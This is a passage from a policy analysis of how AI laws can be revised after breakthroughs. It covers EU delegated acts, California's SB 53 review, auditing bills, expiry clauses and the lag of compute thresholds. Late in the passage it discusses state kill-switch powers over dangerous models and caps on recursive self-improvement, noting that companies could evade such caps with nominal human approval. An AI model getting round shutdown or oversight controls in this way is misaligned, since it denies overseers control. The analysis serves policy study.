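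The episode gives proponents limited encouragement. A legal doctrine of secrecy has survived for eighty years, but when someone challenged it, the information came out anyway. A better training algorithm also has far more peaceful uses than a bomb design. Voluntary restraint has a better precedent in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks. But there were few of them, and no companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars depended on the results.

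The third objection is that a halt would deprive people of benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up valuable abilities, but think this is worth it to avoid a serious risk of extinction. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI systems and let scientists keep developing specialised ones for drug discovery or new materials. Some worry that tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments, but Scher and colleagues consider this less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence.

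The exemption for specialised research would be hard to apply to the most important discoveries. An official reading proposals for AlexNet and the transformer, which began as a translation method, would probably have classed both as harmless applications. To stop the next such idea, the treaty's research office would have to recognise its importance before its inventors did, or forbid much ordinary research in case some of it turned out to be important.

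## Provisions for revising the law

Supporters of flexible regulation think nobody needs to recognise an important idea in advance, as long as governments can change the law soon after a new method's capabilities become clear. How well that works depends on who may change the law, which parts they may change and how long they take.

### What the European Commission may change

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes by delegated act, a regulation it writes under powers granted by the Parliament and Council. It consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. After it adopts the act, the Parliament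 and Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the change becomes law. The whole process might take about six months, but the Commission has not yet changed the threshold, so nobody knows how long it takes in practice.

Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can alter only "non-essential elements" of a law. Lowering a number is clearly allowed. If type (c) systems made it meaningless to speak of one model with one set of abilities, the Commission would almost certainly have to propose new legislation and take it through the Parliament and Council.

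Designating a single model is faster, because neither institution can veto it. The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which it may also update by delegated act, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation is probably the most useful European power after a sudden breakthrough. The Commission could designate the first few models built with the new method while it prepared a new threshold, as long as it knew who had built them.

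### California's yearly review

SB 53 gives no official a comparable power. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency change the bill's compute threshold by regulation starting in 2027. But the $100 million cost condition would have remained, so cheaper models would still have been exempt.

The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend changes to the Legislature, which does not have to adopt them. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which probably left out the attack on Hugging Face. Governor Newsom had to ask for advice on that definition separately, in the State of California's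 *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria and better than a capability test on the third. The department must also listen to interested groups and follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. The department could still recommend a capability-based trigger, but these criteria make it easier to justify moving the compute threshold than replacing it.

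Under the statute, the definition should also fit models "at the frontier", which may leave out dangerous models behind it. Suppose a model of 2026 could help someone cause a disaster, and a start-up matches it in 2029 with a hundredth of the compute. The start-up's model would be far behind the frontier by then, and a department following its instructions would have little reason to recommend covering it. The European wording about the state of the art has a similar bias, and American officials similarly followed the market when they kept raising export limits on computers.

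The review also needs evidence. According to Ziosi, SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma between acting too early and too late by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. But its disclosure duties mostly concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it produces the least evidence about models below that threshold.

The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments on the definitions at the end of May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face in July and McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models on 4 December. The department can still consider both, because the statute requires it to assess recent developments, but it had only four weeks left when McCandlish disclosed the figures.

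### Laws that expire

A legislature can also give a law an expiry date, which forces it to revisit the subject. This works well against rules that have become pointless. It is riskier for safety rules, because they can lapse without anyone deciding they should.

An AI law with an expiry date could lapse just after a breakthrough had made it more necessary. American security rules for high-risk chemical plants, which dated from 2007, lapsed on 28 July 2023, although the chemicals were no less dangerous than before. The House of Representatives had voted 409–1 that week to extend the rules, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored them.

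The AI Act gives the Commission the power to issue delegated acts for five years from August 2024. That power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or Council objects.

Expiry dates are more useful for emergency rules. An agency could impose a rule as soon as a new method appeared, and the rule would expire after a year unless the legislature confirmed it. The temporary American ban on fentanyl-related substances worked much like this, though Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent.

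### Private bodies with public goals

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, would leave much of the technical revision to private organisations. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack democratic legitimacy. In their proposal, a government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better methods.

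If the public goal didn't mention how AI works, it could still apply after any of the four types of breakthrough. A private regulator could replace its tests each year without waiting for a legislature, and one that failed to adapt would, in theory, lose its licence.

But developers would choose and pay the organisations that judged them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed, and were paid by the companies selling them. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by checking whether private regulators achieve the required outcomes. That is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud but much harder for rare catastrophes, because a regulator whose clients haven't yet caused one may be competent or lucky.

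California has adopted part of this approach. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that on 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. His order of 18 September set a 1 May 2027 deadline for the verification criteria and moved the register's deadline up to December 2027.

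The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the scheme as it stood in June, before the final changes. A state commission would publish minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for developers who wanted to go well beyond it. Outside experts could propose advanced standards, and the commission would review all of them at least once a year. That would let the state update its tests without new legislation. But the June bill did not require any developer to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. The bill therefore lacked the compulsion that Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends on.

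### What the November report would add

Hadfield was also one of four outside experts who advised on the report that California published on 18 November 2026. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more incidents and keep verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

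As summarised, none of these depends on training compute, so a type (a) or (b) breakthrough would not necessarily make them ineffective. A bill would still have to define whom each duty covers, because officials can't supervise every company that makes AI. In his order, Newsom had asked about placing verifiers inside "large frontier developers", a term that SB 53 ties to its compute threshold. If legislators reuse that term, a company whose models all fall below the threshold would not have to admit the verifiers.

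Testing throughout deployment suits type (c) better than a single test before release. Verifiers could examine a system again after it learns something new, though they would still face the problem of a thousand copies developing differently.

The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). It would work for almost any kind of AI that a known company runs on its own computers, including today's leading closed models. It would not work against downloaded copies or a type (d) system built at home.

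A cap on recursive self-improvement needs a definition, which can also become outdated. The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". This could miss a type (c) system, which might never have a distinct successor. A company could also avoid the cap by keeping one person in the process to approve changes that nobody understood. A cap based on how much AI speeds up research would avoid both problems, although METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the speed-up is hard to measure. Of all the recommendations, incident reporting depends least on how an AI system is built.

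### The costs of frequent changes

If a developer plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and the state lowers the threshold to 10^25 halfway through training, the developer may have to add audits and security measures it hadn't planned for. Legislators can exempt runs that have already started, but then the new rule won't cover the models most likely to appear soon. A better compromise might be to let the run continue but require the developer to meet the new duties before release.

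Letting officials revise the law quickly also moves power away from elected legislatures. The European procedure keeps a veto for the Parliament and Council, which seems sufficient for a change of threshold. A power to cap research is much larger, because officials could restrict a company's most valuable work without another vote. Such a power created under Newsom would soon pass to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Congress would have to spell out any similar federal power clearly, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

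Each revision gives companies another chance to weaken the rules. Large developers can afford to send lawyers every year, but most of the people the rules protect don't know a review is happening. Trade associations opposed SB 813 and AB 1405. One of them, the Business Software Alliance, argued that California would add to a patchwork of standards while national and international ones were still developing, which is a reasonable concern for a company that sells in all fifty states.

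Companies sometimes push for stricter rules too. Anthropic has asked for a lower compute threshold, and OpenAI supported both auditing laws. But rich companies may also support rules that hurt smaller rivals more. California's technology department reserves the right to publish the comments it receives with the senders' names, which would at least let outsiders see who asked for what.

### How long changes have taken

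California provides the best dates for measuring how quickly expert advice can become a frontier AI law, because the state has done this once and is now trying to do it again. The first report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out on 17 June 2025 with the press release *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Governor of California, 2025). An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

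| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First report, June 2025 | SB 53 signed, September 2025 | 3½ months |
| First report, June 2025 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 6½ months |
| SB 53 signed, September 2025 | Second report, November 2026 | 13½ months |
| Second report, November 2026 | New duties in force, January 2028, if passed in an ordinary 2027 session | 13½ months |
| SB 813 signed, September 2026 | Criteria for verifiers due, May 2027 | 7½ months |
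| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's comparable method, January 2025 | 4 months |

The recommendation became binding law in six and a half months, which is impressive, but SB 53 was already before the Legislature when the experts reported. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in the thirteen and a half months between the bill's signing and the second report.

Politics accounts for much of the delay. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom's September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch". The state already had a draft of that provision in 2024 but lacked a governor willing to sign it.

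The next change could come faster. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the November report, and that Newsom plans another order so agencies can prepare before the bills pass. He would prefer a special session because laws could then take effect immediately. The state constitution requires a two-thirds vote for immediate effect; otherwise, laws take effect on the 91st day after the session ends. A new Legislature takes office on 7 December, so the decision will probably fall to Becerra, who has promised to move quickly.

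In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue that states are more likely than Congress to act quickly, and expect that California could pass such a law early in 2027. They report that some people expect recursive self-improvement as soon as next summer. If those people are right, a law that took effect in January 2028 would be too late.

### Gradual and sudden change

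Suppose officials set a threshold correctly for the evidence they have, but L years pass before it binds anyone and another T years before the next revision replaces it. With r again standing for the yearly gain in efficiency, the threshold will by then be too high by a factor of

r^(L + T)

California stopped taking comments in June 2026, and a new threshold might bind developers in January 2028, so L is about 1.6. With yearly revisions after that, T is 1. At the slow rate of progress, where r is 3, the threshold would end up about 17 times too high. If the Commission revised its threshold every year and took six months each time, it would end up about 5 times too high. Officials could allow for errors of this size by initially setting the threshold lower. Legislators could also write a yearly reduction into the statute, as they do when they link a minimum wage to prices, so that nobody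 would have to agree on a new number every time.

If r is 16, the factors are roughly 1,300 for California and 64 for the Commission. A threshold that allowed for an error by a factor of 1,300 would cover many harmless models. So even for gradual change, the usual legislative procedure is adequate only if progress stays near the bottom of the published estimates, while a delegated act can handle somewhat faster progress.

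If a breakthrough cuts the necessary compute by a further factor of B, the error grows by a factor of B on the day developers adopt it. Officials can't allow for this beforehand because they don't know how large B will be, so revision can only shorten the period in which the law is wrong. A delegated act started on the day o1-preview appeared would probably still have been waiting for the Parliament and Council when DeepSeek published its comparable method.

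Major changes in AI methods have come roughly once every five years on average. If they come at random and legislators need 18 months to catch up with each, the rules would be out of date about 26% of the time. If breakthroughs came twice as often, the figure would be about 45%. These are upper estimates, because not every new method would make the rules fail. But officials know least about the new systems in the months after a breakthrough, so the share of time probably understates the danger.

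The 18 months also depend on somebody recognising the change when it happens. The commission in the June version of SB 813 had seven seats, including two for businesses that develop or use AI, one for a workers' representative and one for the head of the state's accountancy board. Only one seat required experience in AI safety research. Verifiers working inside the laboratories would be more likely to notice a new method early, and they could warn the state if the law let them report experiments as well as finished models.

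Governments also compete with AI companies for people who could do this work. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's November report about carrying out SB 53 has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, now works at OpenAI.
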